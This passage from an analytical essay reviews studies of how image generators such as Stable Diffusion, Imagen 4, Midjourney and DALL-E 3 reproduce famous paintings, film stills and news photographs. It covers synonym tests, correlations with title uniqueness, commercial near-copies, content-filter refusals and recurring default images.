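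The results varied widely between works. Imagen 4 reused more than SDXL on average, but for *Nighthawks*, SDXL reused 81% of the patches and Imagen 4 only 12%, although both produced a recognisable version every time. Whether a model copies a particular painting evidently depends on more than the painting's fame or the model's general tendency to copy.

Recognition was higher for films, series and animations, ranging from 68% of titles with Flux Schnell and SDXL to 87.5% with Stable Diffusion 3. Average visual reuse was between 0.19 and 0.29. But the scoring was also easier, because each output had many images it could match. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic collected up to 50 Google results for each title, kept those that resembled one another, and compared each output with the closest one.

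A film also has posters, stills and publicity photographs that show the same actors in different poses. Learning the look of *Breakfast at Tiffany's* is closer to learning a person's face than to learning one photograph, so these results are only loosely relevant to iconic images.

### Swapping one word

A title can also describe what a picture shows, as "Lady with an Ermine" does, so an output may resemble the work even if the model never learned it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's tests with altered prompts come close to ruling this out, although that wasn't their purpose.

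In one test, a language model replaced one word of each title with a synonym, turning "The Scream" into "The Shriek". In the other, a related model wrote a plain description of each work from its image, leaving out the title, artist, location and other identifying details. The description of *The Scream* includes a figure on a bridge clutching its face under a red and orange sky. The researchers checked all the new prompts by hand.

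They then counted how many of the titles that had worked before still led to a recognisable version:

| Model | Still recognised with a synonym | Still recognised with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 12.0% | 27.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 26.8% | 22.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| SDXL | 23.8% | 27.6% |
| Imagen 4 | 31.3% | 35.2% |

These figures are for works with a single picture. Across all five models, the picture was still reproduced in 22% of cases with the synonym and 25% with the description. For films and series, the figures were 20% and 39%. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic conclude that models often reproduce iconic pictures even when the wording changes. The more striking result, however, is that changing the wording usually prevented reproduction.

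The reworded prompts also provide the study's best evidence of influence. If the outputs had resembled the works only because the titles describe them, "The Shriek" should have worked nearly as well as "The Scream", and a full description should have worked better. Instead, about three-quarters of the resemblances disappeared. Most of them must therefore depend on a link the model has learned between the title's exact wording and the work.

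Some of the loss could be due to chance, since a title that passed with only one output in ten might fail the next time even with the same wording. Running the original titles again with new starting noise would show how many drop out this way. Successful titles worked in about two-thirds of attempts, so chance probably explains only a small part of the loss.

This result seems to contradict the study of the 26 photographs, where descriptions worked better than names and doubled the share of viewers who recognised the original. Two differences explain much of this. The comparison above includes only works whose titles had already succeeded, so it could not show descriptions succeeding where titles failed. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's descriptions also avoided names, while some of van Noord and Garcia's named people such as Che Guevara and Buzz Aldrin.

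When the outputs still evoked a work after its title was reworded, they reused less of the original picture. The exact title therefore seems to affect both whether the model evokes a work and how closely it copies the original.

### What goes with recognition

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared recognition in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with eight features of the works and their titles to find out why some titles work and others don't. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the works on two measures. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the measures are unrelated.

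| Feature | Works with one picture | Films and series |
|---|---|---|
| Year of creation | −0.63 | −0.10 |
| Text uniqueness | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Predicted memorability of the picture | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Number of related training pictures | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Concreteness of the title's words | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Number of Wikidata links | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Memorability of the title's words | 0.06 | −0.05 |
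| Image uniqueness | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Text uniqueness is the only feature with a strong link to recognition in both groups. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic calculated it by finding the LAION-400M captions whose embeddings were closest to the title's and averaging their distances from the title's embedding. The result fits the caption experiments, in which a distinctive caption led the model to produce one particular picture.

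Text uniqueness is an imperfect measure of competition for the words, though, because it ignores the pictures that go with the captions. If the closest captions to "The Starry Night" all belonged to posters of the painting, the title would have a low score even though nothing was competing with the painting. Naseh and colleagues measured competition more directly by calculating how many of the pictures captioned with certain words showed Van Gogh's work. A similar calculation for the 374 titles might give an even stronger correlation.

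The link with the number of training pictures is weak, but this is poor evidence that repetition hardly matters. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic counted pictures that resembled the work and had its title in the caption, but they excluded near-duplicates of the original. If many near-duplicates stayed in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, the count omits much of the repetition in that data.

The counts also come from LAION-400M rather than the real training set, and errors in them would tend to weaken any correlation. Recognition was highest for works with both a distinctive title and many related pictures, so repetition may help mainly when the title is distinctive.

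Extra fame made no clear difference for works with a single picture. The correlation with the number of Wikidata links was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. But every work on the list had more than 20 links, so the study did not compare famous works with little-known ones. It shows that famous works influence outputs when a prompt gives their titles, but not that they do so more than other works would.

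The link with predicted memorability suggests that a model may learn striking pictures more easily. Two of the 26 photographs give some reason to doubt this, although two counterexamples from such a small set are weak evidence. In Saleh and van Noord's ranking by a different memorability program, *Migrant Mother* came third and *Tank Man* third from last. Yet none of van Noord and Garcia's viewers recognised *Migrant Mother* in the outputs, while most recognised *Tank Man* in the output made from its description.

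Colour may also affect the scores. Saleh and van Noord found that a version of *Accidental napalm* with a red filter scored 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the original. A colourful painting or album cover could therefore score higher than a black-and-white press photograph, regardless of subject.

None of these correlations shows what causes recognition. Works with distinctive titles may also be older, more often painted, or more widely sold as posters. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic acknowledge that separating such factors would require controlled experiments, such as training on the same painting under two different titles.

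### Famous works with everyday titles

The clearest failures are works that are common in the training data but have ordinary titles. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic give "The Kiss", "Wish You Were Here" and "A Night at the Opera" as examples. All three occur frequently in LAION-400M and have a text uniqueness below 0.1, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 hardly ever evoked them.

"Wish You Were Here" is a 1975 album by Pink Floyd, but people also write the phrase on postcards, and the band Badfinger had used it for an album a year earlier. Captions with these words therefore give a model little basis for connecting them with one cover. "The Dark Side of the Moon" is also an ordinary phrase, yet prompting a model with it produces the prism from Pink Floyd's cover. Perhaps few web pictures of the far side of the moon are captioned with those words, so a larger share of the captions that use them refer to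 the album.

"The Kiss" is more complicated because many famous works have that title. Klimt, Munch and Hayez each painted one, Rodin carved one in marble, and there are also films and photographs. The scoring compares the outputs with only one of these works. If the reference was Klimt's painting, an output that resembled Rodin's sculpture would count as a failure, even though a famous work had influenced it. Near-zero recognition therefore means that the title doesn't reliably evoke the chosen work, but other works called "The Kiss" could still have influenced the outputs.

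These examples support the explanation that everyday words prevented "Migrant Mother" from evoking Lange's photograph. They are better evidence for it than *Migrant Mother* itself, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic confirmed that many related pictures had the title in their captions, so a shortage of pictures can't easily explain why "The Kiss" failed.

### Paintings and news photographs

The 767 titles provide little direct evidence that models learn paintings well and news photographs badly, though the two studies together might suggest this and it may be true. Only 3.3% of the titles, or about 25 works, are photojournalism, and the models' results combine these with paintings and album covers.

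Imagen 4's outputs, for example, evoked 233 of the 374 works, or 62%. The rate for the works other than the 25 photographs would be 67% if the outputs evoked none of the photographs and 60% if they evoked all of them. Since the overall rate is compatible with either case, it cannot contradict the weak results for the 26 photographs.

Older works did much better, which indirectly supports a difference between paintings and album covers, because the old works on the list are mostly paintings and the newer ones include all the album covers. Among the 26 photographs, which date from 1936 to 2015, van Noord and Garcia found no apparent relationship between a picture's year and how often viewers recognised it. This suggests that being a painting matters more than being old. Calculating the correlation separately for paintings and for album covers would test this.

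De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that older works do better because people reproduce artworks more often online. Copyright probably contributes. Anyone can print a Van Gogh on a mug, while a picture agency may charge for a press photograph. Shops that sell such mugs have good reason to put the painting's title in the caption, and pictures of different mugs, posters and shirts can remain in the training data after deduplication. A newspaper that prints *Saigon execution* may write a caption about the war or the photographer instead of using the title.

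Copies do seem to help among the news photographs. By Smits and Ros's counts, viewers recognised the 13 most copied photographs in 19% of cases when the prompt was the name, compared with 7% for the 13 least copied. When it was a description, the figures were 36% and 16%. But viewers probably also knew the most copied photographs better, which may explain part of the difference.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from how they counted success. Suppose one in five outputs for a title evokes the work. The chance that at least one of ten outputs does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic would probably count the title as recognised. Van Noord and Garcia showed viewers one randomly chosen output per prompt, which would evoke the work only 20% of the time.

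The standard for a single output also differs. An output passes De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's test if its similarity is above 0.7, while van Noord and Garcia's viewers had to name or describe the source without seeing it. The 26 photographs allow a rough comparison of the two standards. Outputs made from descriptions of those photographs had an average similarity of about 0.74, so many would have passed, but viewers recognised the original in only 26% of cases. Some of this gap could be due to differences between versions of CLIP, or to viewers who had never seen the photographs. Still, the cut-off seems too lenient for news photographs, perhaps because two unrelated pictures of soldiers are more alike than two unrelated album covers.

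The photographs could be compared with the 374 works on the same scale by counting how many of the 26 names led to at least one output above 0.7 in ten attempts. The comparison could also be made the other way, by showing viewers one random output for each of 26 famous paintings, a test small enough to run in an afternoon.

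## What commercial image generators do with famous pictures, asked for or not

Anyone can run tests on Stable Diffusion, but the companies behind Midjourney and DALL-E 3 don't release their models or training data. Outsiders learn how these systems handle famous pictures mostly from users, journalists and lawsuits, and these sources tend to present their most striking examples.

### *Afghan Girl* and the Joker

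In July 2023, the illustrator Karla Ortiz testified on copyright to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (Ortiz, 2023) shows Steve McCurry's *Afghan Girl* next to a Midjourney version of it, to support her claim that image generators often produce near-copies of their training data. She does not give the prompt, the version number or the number of attempts. Midjourney also lets users include an existing picture in the prompt, so the likeness may not have come from the model alone. Ortiz was suing Midjourney at the time and had good reason to choose a striking pair.

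The example is still believable, since *Afghan Girl* was one of the few photographs that Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes came close to reproducing when given only the name. But resemblance to this photograph can also be deliberate. In *The Second Gaze*, the artist known as Ganbrood describes using generative AI in 2025 to recreate the girl's likeness from a shifted viewpoint, as a confrontation with the original. Someone who saw that portrait online without the explanation could easily think the generator had produced the likeness without being asked for it.

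The best-known near-copies are of film stills. Users posted them on X in December 2023, when they began testing an early release of Midjourney 6. The Decoder's *Midjourney's v6 model draws close to copyright infringement with movie scene images* (2023) describes one, made with the prompt "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screens from movie, movie scene", that matched a scene from the film almost exactly, apart from the lighting and colours. The writer tried the same kind of prompt for Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings* and thought that two of the pictures looked close to the original. The article also mentions simple prompts that produce close copies of the *Mona Lisa*.

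A two-hour film has about 170,000 frames, so someone searching through them can easily find one that loosely resembles a generated picture. An almost exact match is much harder to explain by chance, so the Joker picture is good evidence that Midjourney had trained on that scene. It had probably done so many times, because publicity stills and trailers spread a few moments of a film very widely.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film concept artist who had made some of the early examples, then experimented more systematically. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, they report finding hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games in two weeks. They published many of the pictures with their prompts, which makes their evidence more useful than Ortiz's. But they don't say how many prompts failed, and they acknowledge that such examples prove copying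 can happen but don't show how often. Midjourney banned Southen and, according to Marcus, also wiped his history, a record that might have helped answer that question.

Lawsuits have the same limitation. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the Hollywood studios' complaint against Midjourney runs to 110 pages, most of which show supposedly infringing pictures. Many such comparisons involve characters like Darth Vader, who appears in thousands of different images, so a good likeness is weak evidence of any one image's influence. Getty Images' suit against the makers of Stable Diffusion includes a more relevant pair, a press photograph of two footballers beside an output with similar uniforms and poses but badly distorted bodies. Few people would call the photograph iconic, so if the resemblance is real, an ordinary press picture can influence a model's output too.

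Only a few of these near-copies appear in research. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) tests a way to detect whether a closed model was trained on a given picture. It uses 74 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorized, but only ten for Midjourney 6.

### Eleven photographs from descriptions

PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI* is the closest thing to a test of commercial systems on iconic photographs. In 2024, a writer for the photography site tried to recreate 11 famous photographs with Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3, making at most two attempts at each. The prompts mostly described the photographs in detail without naming them, their photographers or the people in them. The writer published both the failures and the successes.

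By the writer's account, six of the 11 images led to at least one good likeness. Four of these are also in van Noord and Garcia's set: *V-J Day in Times Square*, *Migrant Mother*, *Afghan Girl* and *Raising the flag on Iwo Jima*. The other two are *Lunch atop a Skyscraper* and Ansel Adams's view of the Tetons and the Snake River. Three attempts clearly failed, and the results for *Earthrise* and the photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston were in between.

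PetaPixel's writer knew which photograph each output was supposed to match and could compare the two side by side, while van Noord and Garcia's viewers had no hints. That may help explain why this result looks much better than the 26% of cases in which those viewers recognised the original from a description.

The writer also kept the best of the four pictures that Midjourney makes for each prompt, while DALL-E 3 returned only one. This difference could explain some of Midjourney's apparent advantage. If one picture in four from either model is a good likeness, the chance of getting at least one from Midjourney is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴) with one attempt and 90% with two. For DALL-E 3, the chances are 25% and 44%.

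*Migrant Mother* is the most interesting success, because Stable Diffusion had failed to reproduce it from either its title or a short description. PetaPixel's prompt specified a black-and-white image from 1936 in which a migrant mother looks into the distance while her two children bury their faces. Midjourney produced what the writer calls a very recognisable version, so the word "migrant" doesn't always override the rest of a prompt. The result fits the explanation that van Noord and Garcia's description lacked detail, but the difference between the models could also explain it.

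This image is weaker evidence that Midjourney had learned Lange's photograph, because the prompt supplied so much of the content. It would be stronger evidence if it reproduced details the prompt left out, such as the mother's hand near her chin, but the writer says only that the hands looked wrong.

Given a prompt for six marines raising a flag on a mountain in 1945, with no description of how they should stand, DALL-E 3 put them in nearly the same arrangement as in Joe Rosenthal's Iwo Jima photograph. The model had probably learned that arrangement from the photograph or from the statues, stamps and parodies that repeat it. Both systems also came very close to Adams's photograph of the Tetons, but this is weaker evidence that they learned the composition from it, because the mountains and the river look much the same in anyone's picture from that spot.

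Detailed prompts did not always produce a close match. The longest prompt, for the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road*, described the clothes of all four men from right to left, yet neither system came close. Including a title or a photographer's name did not guarantee success either. For Henri Cartier-Bresson's *Behind the Gare Saint-Lazare*, DALL-E 3 received the title and year, while Midjourney received the photographer's name and a description of the man jumping over a puddle. The writer calls both results comically bad. With one or two attempts each, these failures could partly be bad luck, but they make it unlikely that either system could recreate whichever famous photograph a user requested.

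### What the systems refuse

Commercial generators also block some requests, often because of a name. DALL-E 3 rejected a PetaPixel writer's prompt that named Muhammad Ali, so the writer asked for "a legendary boxer" instead. *GenAI Confessions* used Stable Diffusion 3 to make new pictures from the captions of images Midjourney had memorized, because DALL-E would not generate many of the recognisable celebrities.

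In March 2024, before the US presidential election, Midjourney's chief executive announced that it would block pictures of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reports that the Associated Press then asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands on a beach. It received a banned-prompt warning, and a second try triggered an abuse alert. Biden appears in Pete Souza's *Situation Room*, one of the 26 iconic photographs, so a prompt that named the people in it would presumably have failed too.

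Other filters react to words whose meaning depends on context. The art historian Benjamin Zweig's essay *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (2025), which is mainly about DALL-E 2, opens with the message quoted in its title. Marcus and Southen report that Microsoft's Bing, which used DALL-E 3, flagged a request for a toilet in a sun-baked landscape as unsafe. Accurate descriptions of *Saigon execution* or *Accidental napalm* would be much more likely to trigger such a filter.

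A refusal doesn't show whether a model has learned a picture. One user showed Marcus and Southen's readers a prompt that first made DALL-E 3 draw the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO and later produced only a refusal. OpenAI had most likely added a block between the two attempts without changing what the model had learned about C-3PO.

Refusals can distort a success rate too. Suppose someone tests the 26 photographs and the system refuses ten, reproduces four and fails to reproduce the other 12. The success rate is 15% if refusals count as failures and 25% if they are excluded. The second figure isn't a fair estimate for all 26 either, because the refused photographs would mostly be those with violence or well-known people.

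### When a generator can look things up

Web search creates the opposite problem. A generator that can search for "Tank Man" and use the photograph as a reference can produce a close copy without having trained on the original. The output would then reflect the search results, and search engines are very good at finding famous pictures. Google's results for the names of the 26 photographs were clearly closer to the originals than Stable Diffusion's outputs were. Adding search to a model could therefore make icons look far more influential in training than they were.

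Some commercial systems also rewrite prompts before the image model receives them. A language model could turn the title "Tank Man" into a full description of a man with shopping bags facing a column of tanks. The resulting likeness might depend on text about the photograph in the language model's training data, even if the image model had never learned the photograph.

If a commercial image generator can search the web, rewrite prompts or refuse requests, whether it copies a famous picture is weak evidence about its training data. A useful test would require switching off web search, recording the rewritten prompt, and counting refusals separately from failed attempts. Usually only the system's developer can do all of this.

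Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3 are now outdated, so we can't infer from their near-copies and refusals how faithfully the leading generators of 2026 reproduce famous photographs, how often they consult the web while generating images, or which icons they refuse to depict. Marcus and Southen suspected that larger models trained on more data might copy more. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's test gave mixed evidence. Imagen 4 and Flux Schnell are both newer than Stable Diffusion 2, but Imagen 4 reused the most of the original pictures and Flux Schnell reused the least.

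### Film frames from a single word

PetaPixel's writer set out to get every photograph in its test. Marcus and Southen also looked for famous pictures that a user had not requested. Midjourney produced recognisable versions of Darth Vader and others from prompts that named no film or character. DALL-E 3 produced a range of well-known characters from just the words "animated toys".

When prompted with only the word "screencap", Midjourney produced pictures closely resembling particular film frames. This is the clearest published case of a commercial generator producing near-copies of specific pictures that the prompt neither named nor described. Similarly, ordinary product phrases made Stable Diffusion reproduce pictures from online shops.

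However, people use the word "screencap" for stills from films and television, so most training pictures with that caption are probably stills, and the model would be more likely to reproduce the most repeated ones. The comparable prompt for iconic photographs would be something like "press photo" or "historic news photograph". If the flag-raising on Iwo Jima kept appearing in response, that would be strong evidence that the photograph influences outputs even when the prompt doesn't aim at it. Neither van Noord and Garcia nor PetaPixel tried this.

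### Pictures that recur across unrelated prompts

Another way to look for unrequested influence is to start with the outputs and see which pictures recur. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) did this with Midjourney in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They define default images as pictures that look alike even though their prompts have nothing in common. They suspect that a model produces these pictures when it can't interpret a prompt.

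The researchers began with 130 short prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They used a LAION search tool to check that each prompt was missing or rare in the dataset. Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures per prompt, and two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye. They found ten recurring pictures, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead" because it shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

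The main weakness of this experiment is that every prompt used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. If the noise is identical and the prompt gives the network almost no information, we should expect similar pictures. When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed, the same prompt produced different default images, which shared only some of their motifs.

They then turned to pictures that real users had made between July 2022 and March 2025. They downloaded about 6.3 million prompts from four of Midjourney's public chat channels and kept 189,432 different ones of up to 25 characters, with four pictures each. From these 757,728 pictures they extracted candidates for default images in three steps:

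1. They grouped pictures with very similar CLIP embeddings.
2. They dropped any group in which half or more of the prompts shared a word.
3. They dropped groups whose prompts had similar meanings, such as "dog" and "labrador".

This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, or just under 5% of the total. Simonen and colleagues warn that this percentage is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole, because they kept only short prompts and square pictures. Half of the groups had five or fewer pictures, and the largest had 100. None of the ten default images from the first experiment appeared in the larger collection, probably because users' pictures started from random noise.

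Ordinary prompts are also less likely to produce default images. When the researchers put a word that Midjourney didn't recognize into a longer prompt, the familiar words mostly determined the picture. They note that including "trump" or even "donald" can put the American president in many different scenes. The famous subject takes over the picture, much as the castle displaced the coaster in Stable Diffusion.

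### Famous pictures or typical ones?

The recurring pictures seem to be typical rather than famous. Portraits of women, birds, clouds and flowers were common in the first experiment. In the larger collection, Simonen and colleagues found cityscapes, towns on floating islands, and people walking up an endless road or staircase. They do not identify any default image as a version of a particular photograph or painting.

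A woman standing alone in front of a landscape reminded the researchers of Caspar David Friedrich, and some pictures from Midjourney 5 reminded them of Hieronymus Bosch and Bruegel. They also connected Lady-Birdhead with the long tradition of feathered hats in portraits, from Titian to Klimt. The image of the woman might have been influenced by Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog*, in which a man seen from behind looks out over misty mountains. But lone figures in front of grand scenery are also common in travel photographs and fantasy art, and the researchers did not compare the default images with any originals.

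Their filtering would also have hidden some of the most likely effects of a famous picture. If *Tank Man* influenced pictures of protests, tanks and lone heroes, the prompts for those pictures would often share words or meanings, so the filters would have removed that group of pictures. The study can detect an icon that appears in response to gibberish, but it would probably miss one that appears whenever someone asks for a related scene.

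Work on open models also suggests that a vague prompt produces a typical image. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues gave five models prompts for subjects such as a farmer, a chef, or a bride and groom. Some prompts named one of six countries and others named none. The researchers clustered the outputs and compared how the images for each country, and those from prompts that named no country, were spread across the clusters. These no-country images were most like those for the United States, with a similarity score of 0.892. The scores between China and Korea (0.888) and between Kenya and Nigeria (0.864) were almost as high.

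Pictures whose prompts named no country therefore resembled American ones about as much as Chinese pictures resembled Korean ones. The clusters were coarse, because the researchers had reduced each picture's CLIP embedding to two numbers before sorting. In all five models, the outputs for the United States and for no country also leaned towards modern scenes. Most iconic news photographs should therefore be less likely to appear unprompted, since a model that draws the present day by default is unlikely to produce the look of 1936 or 1945. Prompts that mention a past decade would be a better way to look for them.

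Newer models may have stronger default styles. *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis, compares four versions and finds that the early ones had only weak default styles, while SDXL had a strong one, especially when prompts gave little guidance. But among pictures that users had shared online, those made with SDXL-based models were more varied in style than those made with models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users write longer prompts and choose fine-tuned versions, so tests with bare prompts probably overstate how uniform everyday outputs are.

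### Do models have generic icons of their own?

Van Noord and Garcia suggest that image generators may have developed their own generic icons, which they describe as "recurring visual concepts and metaphors". Default images recur, but most of them aren't visual concepts or metaphors. Lady-Birdhead, for example, appears when a model can't interpret the prompt, so it doesn't stand for anything in the way that a polar bear on melting ice stands for climate change.

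Better candidates are the scenes that a model produces repeatedly for one idea, such as the crowds walking towards the viewer in Hart's pictures of migrants, or the American flags that Naseh and colleagues found in pictures of astronauts. To test the suggestion properly, researchers could prompt several models with words such as "famine", "freedom" and "climate change", then count how often the same scene appears in the outputs and in the training pictures with the same words. If half of the training pictures for "climate change" showed polar bears and half of the outputs did too, the model would only be repeating a cliché that people had already made. If 90% of the outputs showed them, the model would have made the cliché stronger.

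No study seems to have measured how often individual iconic images appear in outputs for unrelated prompts. Van Noord and Garcia believed theirs was the first study of iconic images in image generation, but they used only prompts aimed at famous works, as did the test of 767 titles. The closest results are the film frames from "screencap" prompts and the wave shaped like Hokusai's that Stable Diffusion drew for "painting" and "wave". Both are selected examples, and their prompts have some connection to the pictures.

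Such a measurement would need a lot of outputs, but not an impossible number. If one output in a thousand showed a trace of Korda's portrait of Guevara, a researcher would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Simonen and colleagues have published their 757,728 pictures with the prompts. At the same rate, about 760 of the pictures would show the beret or the distant gaze from Korda's portrait of Guevara. A researcher could remove the pictures whose prompts mention Guevara, Cuba or revolution and search the rest for the portrait. Repeating the search with a little-known portrait from the same period would show how many matches arise by chance.
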